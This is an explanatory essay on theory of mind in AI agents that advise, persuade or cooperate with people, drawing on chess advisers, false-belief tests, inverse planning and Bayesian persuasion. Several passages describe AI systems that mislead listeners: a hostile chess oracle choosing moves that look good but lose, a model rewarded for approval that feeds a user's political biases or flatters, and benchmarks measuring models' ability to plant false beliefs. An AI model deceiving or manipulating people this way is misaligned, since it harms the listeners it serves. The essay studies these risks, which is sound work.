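# Theory of Mind in AI Agents That Persuade or Cooperate with People

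## The question and the terms it uses

Theory of mind is the ability to explain, predict and influence behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Psychologists have looked for it in apes and young children since the late 1970s. AI researchers now look for it in programs that deal with people, such as chess advisers, writing assistants, chatbots that argue for a policy and teammates in a video game. Some developers give an agent a model of the person it addresses (the listener), which it uses to choose its words or actions. Others train an agent only to win a game against a copy of itself, and bring in people afterwards. It is not obvious which approach produces more useful communication. Communication is useful here if it leaves the listener with more accurate beliefs or with better decisions by the listener's own standards. Changing a listener's mind is not enough,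 because the listener may end up worse informed.

Suppose a weak chess player is allowed to ask an engine, a program that plays far better than any human, for advice once during a game. The engine's top move gives up a knight and wins if the player then finds the only good move on each of the next four turns. The player gives up the knight, misses the second of those moves and loses. The engine's third-ranked move, a quieter one, would have led to a position the player could handle.

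Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, trace this failure to the way engines score moves. An engine such as Stockfish rates a move by the result that follows if play from then on is as good as possible. An adviser could instead rate it by the result that follows if this particular player carries on. For a position $s$ and a move $a$, that rating is

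$$Q^{H}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + V^{H}(s')\right],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next position, and $V^{H}(s')$ is the reward to expect from there on when the human makes all the later decisions. In chess the only reward comes at the end: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss. If the adviser may step in only once, the best advice is the move with the highest $Q^{H}$, because the player will make every later move alone.

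How far the two ratings diverge depends on the player. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) models the chance that someone follows a line of best moves to its end. At each half-move (a move by one side), the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves differ by $\Delta$, measured in hundredths of a pawn. A player finds the better of the two with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0})$, where a smaller $\Delta_0$ means the player is better at telling them apart. The chance of getting through the whole line is the product of these probabilities. Barthelemy sets $\Delta_0$ at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the gap is half a pawn at every step, an expert gets through eight half-moves about 95% of the time and a beginner about 2% of the time, although the engine's evaluation is the same for both. The model is crude because it considers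 only the top two moves, but it fits a complaint that *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) treats as common knowledge, that players borrow moves from engines and then cannot follow them up.

To help a chess player, an adviser needs to estimate how that player will continue. If the player is free to refuse, it also needs to estimate how the advice will look to them. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, imagine a chess "oracle", a program that can only send messages to a player, and ask whether a friendly one might suggest only moves whose value the player can understand. They argue that even a perfect chess program would have something to learn about people. Two positions can both be drawn with best play, yet one is so simple that no grandmaster would go wrong in it, while the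 other requires one precise move after another. The difference lies in what people find hard, which can't be worked out from the rules of chess, so a program would have to learn it by playing people, studying their games or using some similar method.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne test

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper about chimpanzees, in which Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe a belief or a purpose directly, and because inferences about such states can be used to predict behaviour. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, stress that someone who understands how beliefs and desires cause actions can also plan to change them. They reserve the name "planning theory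 of mind" for this use.

The best-known test comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted it from an earlier puppet play. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. A child who points to the basket has predicted Sally's behaviour from a belief that the child knows to be false. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. In the study, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers passed both trials, while 16 of the 20 autistic children, the study's focus, pointed both times to where the marble really was. Children manage the task at about four, according to Leslie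 (1994).

Passing the Sally-Anne test is weaker evidence of theory of mind than it seems. Moore and colleagues object that a child could answer correctly by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to Sally. The child also only watches Sally, whereas an adviser or persuader has to talk to people and get them to do things.

### Games, search and learning

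In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In chess, for example, anything that improves White's prospects reduces Black's by the same amount.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built one from the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and both score whenever either serves a soup. A chess player and a friendly adviser also share a payoff, since both succeed when the player wins, although the player and the opponent do not.

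Tree search chooses a move by looking ahead. The program lists its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, forming a branching tree. It then works backwards from the ends of the branches, assuming that it takes the option with the highest value on its own turns and that the opponent takes the one with the lowest value on theirs. The tree for chess is too large to search to the end, so engines stop early and estimate the value of the positions they have reached. A zero-sum searcher is an agent that picks moves, or statements, by looking for the best sequence against an opponent who wants the opposite outcome.

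In reinforcement learning, a program learns from reward, without needing to be shown the right answer. It tries actions, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

Self-play means training an agent by having it play with or against copies of itself. AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess. It developed its own way of evaluating positions through self-play and reinforcement learning, then beat Stockfish, the strongest engine at the time, without losing a game. Like AlphaZero, the open-source program Leela uses a neural network, trained by self-play without human games, to guide a tree search.

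Imitation learning starts from records of what people did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the program learns to output the action a person chose in a given situation. The Maia chess engines learned this way from tens of millions of human games, with a separate engine for each skill level, and they play without search. Researchers can use a cloned policy as a stand-in for a human player. Narayanan and colleagues estimate $V^{H}$ with a model of this type, which takes the player's rating as one of its inputs.

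### The argument for modelling people

The chess case suggests a general argument, with four premises.

1. How useful a message is depends on what the listener already believes and what the listener will infer from it.
2. Training by zero-sum search does not supply a model of those beliefs and inferences.
3. Agents can learn such a model and act on it.
4. They will use it for the listener's benefit.

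Therefore, agents that model people communicate more usefully than agents trained only to win.

Premise 1 is close to common sense. People leave out what their companion already knows and simplify explanations for someone who is struggling, as Street (2024) points out in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, a survey of what the same habit might do in language models. In Street's example, a user types "Help me file my tax return". The user may want a tax adviser, to complete the form alone, or to learn how filing works, and no single reply suits all three equally well. But some messages help nearly every listener, such as a warning to drivers that the bridge ahead is down. The premise gives an agent a reason to model the individual only where a message that suits one listener would fail another.

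Premise 2 depends on what the training contains. A zero-sum searcher plans against the best reply it can find, and in self-play the replies come from a copy of itself, so nothing rewards it for learning how people misread a position or a sentence. Such training has a competitive objective and involves no people, but either feature can occur without the other. For example, two copies of an agent can practise a common-payoff game without ever playing with a human. If they later fail with human partners, competition cannot be the cause. The premise also covers only what the training adds. A large language model has learned to predict human writing before anyone trains it to win an argument, so it may already have a good deal of knowledge about people when that training begins.

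Premise 3 makes two claims, one about learning a model of people and one about acting on it, and an agent could satisfy one without the other. Learning a model requires data on how people behave, and game servers and chat logs contain a lot of it. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) propose one way to act on a model, which is to train an assistant to predict the user's reply to a draft and revise the draft before the user sees it. Persuasion can require more than predicting the next reply. An agent that can answer every question about Sally's marble might still fail to ask what the person it is trying to persuade cares about. In an example from Moore and colleagues, someone who wants to talk a friend into a vegan diet would do well to find out whether the friend cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking before deciding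 what to bring up.

Premise 4 gets the least support from the other three. A model of what a listener believes is equally useful for informing and misleading them. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a second oracle, built to make the player lose. The player would stop listening if it proposed terrible moves, so it has to find moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. Whether a move looks good depends on how people judge it, so the hostile oracle needs to understand psychology even better than the friendly one does. A system can also do harm without being designed to. Street describes a user who wants to vote for the candidate who would do most for the community, but who prefers answers that don't challenge their existing political biases. A system that predicts the user's reactions well and is rewarded for the user's approval has a strong incentive to supply those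 answers. Without premise 4, the other three support only the weaker conclusion that an agent with a model of its listener is better at producing whatever effect its training rewarded.

The rival view is that competition between agents can force them to reveal useful information, whatever they care about. Miller and colleagues also suggest having the friendly and the hostile oracle debate their recommendations in front of the player, which might have this effect. On this view, an agent may not need a model of the individual to persuade or help them, since stock arguments, practised rhetoric and facts that are new to the listener can work on many people.

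## Modelling beliefs, predicting behaviour and imitating people

Premise 3 of the argument for modelling people is about agents that learn "a model" of their listener. That term, like the looser "human-like agent model", could refer to any of three things researchers build, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

A behaviour model takes what an observer knows about a person's situation and history, $h$, and returns the probability of each action $a$ the person might take next, $P(a \mid h)$. It can be a table of past choices or a large neural network, and no part of it has to represent a belief.

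A belief model reaches the same kind of prediction by a longer route. It gives a probability to each combination of a belief $b$ and a goal $g$ that the person might have, and it contains a rule for how someone with that belief and that goal would act:

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_{b,\,g} P(a \mid b, g)\, P(b, g \mid h).$$

A human-like policy is a rule the agent uses to choose its own actions, such that its choices resemble the ones people make in the same situations.

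The same network can serve as a behaviour model in one program and as a human-like policy in another. When one of the Maia chess engines plays a game, it makes the move it predicts a human player would make, including blunders, so its network serves as a human-like policy. The chess adviser of Narayanan and colleagues uses a similar network as a behaviour model, to estimate how the player it advises will continue, and can still recommend moves that no human would find. The training does not require the network to represent what a player believes about the position.

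The rule that people look for things where they last saw them is a simple behaviour model, and it passes the Sally-Anne test, as Moore and colleagues point out. But if Anne telephones Sally during her walk and tells her that the marble is in the box, Sally will look there, while the rule still predicts that she will go to the basket, where she last saw it. Someone could add an exception for phone calls, but would then need another for calls that Sally doesn't believe. A belief model needs no exceptions, because it tracks only whether an event changed what Sally believes. Very young children seem to cope with this case. *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, which uses a variant of the Sally-Anne story, reports that infants of that age take account of what someone has told an absent person.

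The difference matters most when an agent tries something new. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that people use theory of mind to plan interventions nobody has tried before, for example in teaching or in calming someone down, and to predict their effects. They contrast it with two methods that need less computation. One is a statistical model of other people's actions, which is a behaviour model. The other uses no model of people, and the agent simply repeats whatever has had good effects on them in the past. A chatbot could learn in this way that flattery wins approval, without predicting how any particular user will react. Both methods can work well when the agent has plenty of experience, but they are less reliable in situations unlike any it has encountered.

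Whether an agent should also behave like a person is a separate question. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI, editors Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) ask whether a machine could have the advantages of theory of mind without human biases. They suspect that these biases are useful because they foster trust and save computation, but they end by suggesting that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be the goal. Separating an agent's model of people from its own policy removes part of the difficulty, because an adviser has to predict its listener's biases but doesn't have to share them. It may still need to act in ways its listener can follow, which is a reason for a human-like policy even in an agent with an excellent belief model.

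### Inferring a belief from an action

A belief model has to infer beliefs from what people do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed an account of how people do this. Planning starts from a belief and a goal and arrives at an action. Inverse planning starts from the action and asks which beliefs and goals would have led to it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{belief}, \text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief}, \text{goal})\; P(\text{belief}, \text{goal}).$$

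The last term is the prior, the probability of the belief and goal before the observer saw anything. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that belief and goal would act this way.

Suppose a woman wants a screwdriver, which is in one of two drawers. An onlooker has no idea which drawer she believes it is in, so each belief has a prior of 0.5. She opens the left drawer. Someone who believed the screwdriver was on the left would do so with probability 0.9. Someone who believed it was on the right would do so with probability 0.2, perhaps by mistake. The probability that she believes it is on the left is therefore

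$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

If the onlooker knows that the screwdriver is on the right, there is a good chance that she is mistaken and that the onlooker could help by telling her where it is.

The result depends heavily on the prior. If the onlooker had seen her watch somebody put the screwdriver in the right-hand drawer, the prior for "left" might be only 0.1. The same action would then raise the probability to only 0.33, so a slip of the hand would be the more likely explanation.

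The inference also depends on knowing what she wants. Suppose there is an even chance that she wants the tape instead, which she knows is on the left, and that in this case she opens the left drawer with probability 0.9 wherever she thinks the screwdriver is. With even priors on the two beliefs, the probability that she believes the screwdriver is on the left falls from 0.82 to 0.62, because she may have opened the drawer for the tape. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) therefore infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also infers what the person could perceive.

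Inverse planning usually gets likelihoods like the 0.9 and 0.2 above by assuming that people do what best serves their goals, given their beliefs, with some allowance for error. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, object that people often act from habit, which depends on what brought rewards in the past and not on a plan. The woman may open the left drawer because the screwdriver lay there for ten years, even though she remembers moving it last week. An observer who assumes that she is planning will wrongly infer that she thinks it is still there. A behaviour model with a record of the drawers she has opened would predict her next move better. Since a belief model isn't always the better predictor, an agent may benefit from using both.

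### Beliefs about beliefs

People also have beliefs about one another's beliefs, known as second-order beliefs. Suppose a woman is looking for a screwdriver and a colleague calls out that it is in the right drawer. She may ignore this if she thinks the colleague left before somebody moved it and still believes it is there. To foresee that reaction, the colleague has to consider what she thinks the colleague believes. Beliefs can be nested further, as in the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is.

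That question may be easy even though it looks very hard, as *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines the belief at every layer, and anyone who knows where the cake is will answer correctly. The paper therefore counts how many different events a reader must distinguish to answer a question, and applies this count to the most deeply nested questions in three well-known benchmarks. Only 36.2% of these questions in ToMi required a separate event for every layer, as did 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence of reasoning about nested beliefs.

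You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions that did need a separate event for each layer, and put them to four recent language models without asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-6 Sol answered 92% correctly when the question concerned one person's belief and 62% when it concerned a belief about a belief. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 33%. At four layers, the four models averaged 20%. In a small pilot, people got a third of the questions right overall, but they could not reread the stories, so a direct comparison with the models would be unfair.

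An explicit belief model improved accuracy in a study by You et al. Each language model converted a story once into a list of records of who witnessed what and who knew about it, and an ordinary computer program then looked up the answers. On the questions based on narratives, average accuracy was 77%, compared with 55% when the same models reasoned step by step in words.

### What a correct answer reveals about a language model

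Language models can pass the Sally-Anne test, but a correct answer doesn't show whether they use a belief model or something closer to the "last saw it" rule. One way to find out is to change the story. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered such stories to remove the false belief, for example by making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief. According to the survey, later work traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of the physical situation, so they don't prove that the model had only learned the pattern of the story. A model that doesn't work out that people can see through a transparent bag will get the belief wrong even if it reasons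 correctly from what people see.

Researchers can also look inside the network. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in one respect, such as whether a character saw an object move. They then copied the output of a single attention head from the model's run on one story into its run on the other. An attention head is a component that carries information from one part of the text to another. If the copy pushed the model towards the other location, that head had contributed to the answer. Heads in the middle layers signalled whether the character's belief differed from reality. A largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

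Much the same middle-layer heads also mattered in two tasks that did not involve minds. One was a story about an out-of-date photograph, and the other was Python code in which one variable kept a copy of a list that had since changed. Across the network, the effects of individual heads on the belief task and on the code task correlated at 0.90. Signals extracted from photograph prompts even shifted the answers about beliefs slightly more than signals from belief prompts did.

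These findings are evidence against the idea that the model only reproduces a familiar story, since the same mechanism works on code, but they do not show a full belief model. A photograph can be out of date, like a belief, but it has no desires and does not act. A belief model must combine a belief with a goal to derive an action, and the Sally-Anne test hardly examines that step because everyone knows Sally wants her marble. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the network has other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

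### Answering questions, changing beliefs and using them

An agent that talks to people may need not only to report their beliefs but also to plan how to change them, or to choose its own actions in light of them. Wu, Schulz and Saxe explain in *How to Change a Mind* that if beliefs and desires jointly cause behaviour, getting someone to act requires instilling both the relevant belief and the relevant desire, whereas removing either should be enough to stop them. For example, telling someone which drawer holds the screwdriver will not make them open it if they have decided to call an electrician.

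Moore and colleagues test this kind of planning with a persuasion game played in conversation. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests it without conversation. In its test, NCP-ExploreToM, the participant receives a list of goals, for example that Olivia should believe the laptop is in the break room while it is actually in reception and she is in the cafeteria. The participant can move people and objects but can't tell anyone anything. One solution, which gives the participant Anne's role in the Sally-Anne story, is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception.

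Slater and colleagues combined 120 sets of goals with five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Six language models attempted all of them. Forty people attempted 15 each, so every task had one human attempt. Where the goals included a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%. GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time, and the other models did worse.

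The human result is a modest standard, because the participants were recruited on the online platform Prolific, had passed two practice tasks, and were using an unfamiliar drag-and-drop display. The newest model that Slater and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. The task is also simpler than dealing with people, because the characters go wherever the participant sends them and don't consider the participant's motives.

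Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goals and answered questions about who believed what. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the false-belief tasks but brought about the required beliefs in only 34%. It was much better at predicting what people would believe after a sequence of events than at finding a sequence that would produce those beliefs. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions, but often succeeded on different tasks. It achieved the goals in 74 tasks where it had got at least one question wrong, and failed in 62 where it had answered every question correctly. Slater and colleagues suggest that models trained to act as agents may do better when a problem calls for actions.

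People and models alike found it easier to induce true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, because it suggests that models may be better at honest influence than at deception. A less comforting explanation is that inducing true beliefs may take very little planning. Letting someone see what is there is usually enough to give them a true belief, while a false belief requires hiding something at the right moment. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, did about as well as GPT-5 and the human participants when all the beliefs to be induced were true, but completed only one of the 440 tasks that included a false belief. The gap between the two kinds of task was also much smaller for GPT-5 than for the models in the middle of the ranking, so it offers little protection against the models most capable of deceiving people.

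Using a belief in a shared task is another separate ability. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a scheduling example. Three people, A, B and C, want to meet at the earliest time that suits them all, and all start out believing that everyone is free at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00. B then can no longer make 14:00 and tells only A. C can no longer make 15:00 and also tells only A. A model asked what each person would propose should answer 16:00 for A, 15:00 for B and 14:00 for C. Only 16:00 suits all three, but a model that gives that answer for everyone has failed to account for B and C not knowing about each other's change.

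The main experiment used five people, sixteen time slots and five meetings, and some existing commitments could be moved for a penalty. Yin and colleagues asked models for each person's beliefs about all the calendars and, separately, for the workable plan with the lowest penalty given what that person knew. On a matched set of 455 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 got every belief right but produced the best plan in 309, or 67.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, got all the beliefs right in 66 cases and the plan right in 227.

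A model can find the right plan without the right beliefs partly because the plan may depend on only a few calendar entries, and partly because of how plans are scored. In 96.1% of a slightly larger set of cases, a plan that was optimal for the true calendars was also optimal from the person's own point of view. The two differed in only 19 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved all 19, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved ten each, and the two smallest models solved none. Claude's 67.9% therefore mostly measures how well it schedules. When Yin and colleagues gave Claude the correct beliefs in symbolic form, its share of optimal plans on a comparable set rose from 69% to 84%, so stating the beliefs helped, but some of the difficulty was in the calendar arithmetic.

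Yin and colleagues also ran simulated household jobs, in which a model coordinates agents who have seen different things. Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 of 40 jobs on its own and 30 when told what each agent believed. Claude, which had almost no room to improve, went from 38 to 37. When given the agents' beliefs, Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered all 218 questions about where an agent would look for an object, yet it finished only eight of the 40 jobs. The 9-billion-parameter model rarely gave the agents instructions and spent its time exploring. Each model ran each job once, so small differences mean little.

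For premise 3, these results support the claim about learning more firmly than the claim about acting. The newest models in the study can work out what several people believe, at least when the text lists every event and who learns of it. Whether they then act well depends on other skills and varies by model. Gemini found the optimal plan every time on the matched scheduling tasks. A comparison of three fixed scripts on the household jobs also bears on premise 1. A script that put the agents' own beliefs first completed 42 of 43 jobs, while one that put the true state of the world first completed 13, because an instruction giving an object's true location is not much use to someone who has no reason to expect it there. But a script that explored first completed 39, so gathering information worked nearly as well as starting from beliefs.

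*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows the starkest contrast between reporting beliefs and acting on them. In its 300 tasks, teams of language-model agents work in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. Juneja and colleagues rejected any task that the agents could not complete when all of them knew everything, so that failures would reflect problems with sharing knowledge rather than moving objects. On the harder half of the benchmark, none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about their teammates' knowledge.

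That comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts a task as completed only if the model succeeds in all three attempts, but averages single attempts at the questions. On single attempts at both, Gemini-Pro, the best model at answering questions, answered 63.3% correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks. The difference is still large, but completion rates on the hard tasks were bound to be low, since the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed. Results on the standard tasks were mixed. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 completed 12.5% and answered 34.2% correctly. EnactToM therefore shows that models can report a belief and fail to use it, but not that they are generally better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them.

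Juneja and colleagues also read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. Agents asked teammates to work in rooms those teammates could not enter, or sent their few messages to someone who didn't need them. One agent knew which cabinet the team was supposed to use but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

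## What makes a message useful to its listener

The message about the cabinet was true, but it came too late to be useful. Under Premise 1, a message's usefulness depends on the listener's beliefs and inferences, so testing the premise requires a way to measure usefulness.

The measure can start from decisions. Let $s$ be the true state of the world, $a_0$ the action the listener would have taken without the message, and $a_u$ the action they take after hearing message $u$. If $R(a,s)$ is how well an action turns out by the listener's own standards, the usefulness of the message is

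$$R(a_u, s) - R(a_0, s).$$

*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) defines an utterance's helpfulness in much the same way, as the reward that the listener's choices earn in the actual state of the world. It treats honesty as a separate quantity, so a speaker may have to sacrifice some of one for the other.

A message can also be useful by making the listener's beliefs more accurate, measured by the change in the log of the probability the listener assigns to the truth. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind, based on log loss, for communication in general. It suits cases where nobody knows what the listener will do with the information. But beliefs can become more accurate without changing any decision, so when the listener has a particular choice to make and cares about the outcome, the message's effect on that decision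 should take priority. Both measures work best as averages over many occasions, because good advice sometimes turns out badly by chance.

### Two true statements about a fault

Suppose a machine has exactly one fault, which could be A, B or C, and the actual fault is C. A technician has already ruled out A and thinks B and C equally likely. A colleague who knows the answer can truthfully tell her either "It isn't A", which leaves her belief in C at 1/2, or "It isn't B", which raises it to 1. If the colleague doesn't know what she has ruled out, he can only choose between these messages at random, and the technician's belief in C averages 3/4. If she first repairs the fault she thinks likelier, and guesses when they are tied, her chance of making the right repair first is also 1/2, 1 or 3/4.

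As "It isn't A" shows, a true message can be useless. A persuasive message can even harm the listener, because persuasion is measured by progress towards the speaker's goal. A dealer who wants to sell a part for B succeeds by convincing the technician that the fault is B, even though she then pays for a part she doesn't need. Her satisfaction is also a poor measure of usefulness, because she may just be pleased to hear someone agree with her hunch that it was B.

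If the colleague could say "It's C", the colleague would not need to know anything about the technician. What the technician has ruled out matters only because the example forbids that answer. In real conversations, the full answer is often too long or complicated to give, as with everything a doctor knows about a drug, so the speaker has to choose what to leave out. Premise 1 is strongest in those cases.

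### Can a false message be useful?

It can by the decision measure, at least for a while. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated a listener who chooses one of three coloured shapes. Each colour and each shape has a value, and the reward is the sum of the two. A speaker who knows all the values sends one message about one feature before the choice, such as "green is worth 2", and the listener believes it.

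A speaker who cared only about accurate beliefs always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 on average. A speaker who maximised the listener's expected reward from the choice at hand told the truth only 36% of the time, and the listener earned 1.28. For example, this speaker would exaggerate the value of circles if the best available object was a circle. But when the listener used the resulting beliefs in other choices, the average fell to 0.52, slightly less than the listener earned after a randomly chosen true message.

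Sumers and colleagues then had the speaker consider all nine possible objects at once. Its messages were now true 53% of the time, and the listener's average over the various choices rose to 0.95. When the speaker always sent its best message, every message was true and the average reached 1.28. A measure of usefulness should therefore include the later decisions that a belief will affect as well as the next one, and by that measure truth and usefulness mostly go together. The simulated listener believed every message, which probably makes exaggeration look more useful than it would be with a person, who would trust the next message less after noticing it.

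### The rational speech act model

Frank and Goodman's rational speech act model, from 2012, gives a formula for what a helpful speaker will say. The speaker knows the true state $s$ and chooses utterance $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\log L(s \mid u) - \text{cost}(u))\big).$$

$L(s \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener will give to the true state after hearing $u$, so this term contains the speaker's model of the listener. Its logarithm is zero if the listener becomes certain of the truth and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the speaker will never say something that would make the listener rule out the true state. The cost of an utterance is the effort of producing it. The number $\alpha$ controls how consistently the speaker picks the best utterance. As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals*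 (2021) explains, a speaker with $\alpha = 0$ chooses at random among true utterances, and one with an infinite $\alpha$ always picks the best one. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing each utterance's weight by the total of all the weights gives its probability.

If both statements about the fault cost the same, "It isn't A" has weight $(1/2)^\alpha$ and "It isn't B" has weight 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the colleague says "It isn't B" two times in three, and the technician's belief in C averages 5/6. With $\alpha = 3$, the colleague says it eight times in nine, and her belief averages 17/18, or about 0.94. This advantage disappears if "It isn't B" costs $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) more than "It isn't A", because the two weights are then equal and the colleague chooses between the statements at random.

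The formula uses the speaker's estimate of $L$, which may be wrong. Suppose the colleague believes that the technician has ruled out B, when she has actually ruled out A. He now expects "It isn't A" to leave her certain of C. With $\alpha = 1$ he says it two times in three, and her belief in C averages 2/3, which is less than the 3/4 it would average if he chose at random. With $\alpha = 3$ he acts on his mistake more consistently, and the average falls to 5/9. If he always chooses the best message according to his model of her, and the model is right with probability $p$, her belief averages $(1+p)/2$. He therefore does better than choosing at random only if his model is right more than half the time.

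People make this kind of mistake without noticing. In *When teaching breaks down*, adults failed to teach beginners a simple task but reported high confidence that they had taught it well. Their examples were good but did not address wrong hypotheses that beginners found plausible. Their $L$ was a poor estimate of what a beginner believes.

A speaker who is unsure of $L$ can average over the possibilities. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, studied this in a task where a learner travels through a network of points, collecting the reward at each. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection. For an ideal teacher, the value of revealing connection $x$ is

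$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{route})\,\big[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\big],$$

where $K$ is a set of connections that the learner might know and $V(K)$ is the reward on the best route available to someone who knows them. The bracket is the decision measure of usefulness. The probability in front of it comes from inverse planning, because the route the learner took is evidence of what it didn't know. A lazier teacher could ignore the learner and reveal a connection between two high rewards. In some networks both methods pick the same connection, so the lazy teacher loses nothing, but Harootonian and colleagues also built networks in which the lazy choice is much worse.

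An ideal teacher model fitted the choices of most of the language models tested better than any rule that ignored the learner. People were more divided. One group inferred what the learner lacked, while another followed the rewards. In an earlier study, people taught better after being asked to mark three connections that the learner might not know. The language models marked sensible connections when asked, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. The learner was a program that planned perfectly with what it knew, so the results show how the models choose what to teach, not how much a person would learn from them.

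The rational speech act formula can also describe speakers who are not trying to help. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) notes that different assumptions about the speaker's utility lead to different predictions. For the dealer who wants the technician to suspect B, $L(B \mid u)$ replaces $L(C \mid u)$. If he keeps to true statements, he will say "It isn't A", which gives her no information. He chooses this statement using the same accurate model of the technician that a helpful colleague would have.

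### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers an extreme case of this idea, in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge values a correct acquittal as much as a correct conviction, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, and must then report the result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

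With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it points to guilt in 30 cases of each kind. When the judge sees such a result, the probability of guilt is $30/60 = 0.5$, just enough for her to convict all 60.

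| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The prosecutor obtains convictions 60% of the time, although the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, state that in general, with this kind of persuasion, the receiver earns what she would have earned with no information and the sender takes the whole surplus. The judge's gain is exactly zero partly because she is assumed to convict when she is indifferent. If she required a probability of guilt slightly above 0.5, the prosecutor would have to include slightly fewer innocent defendants among those convicted, and she would gain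 a little.

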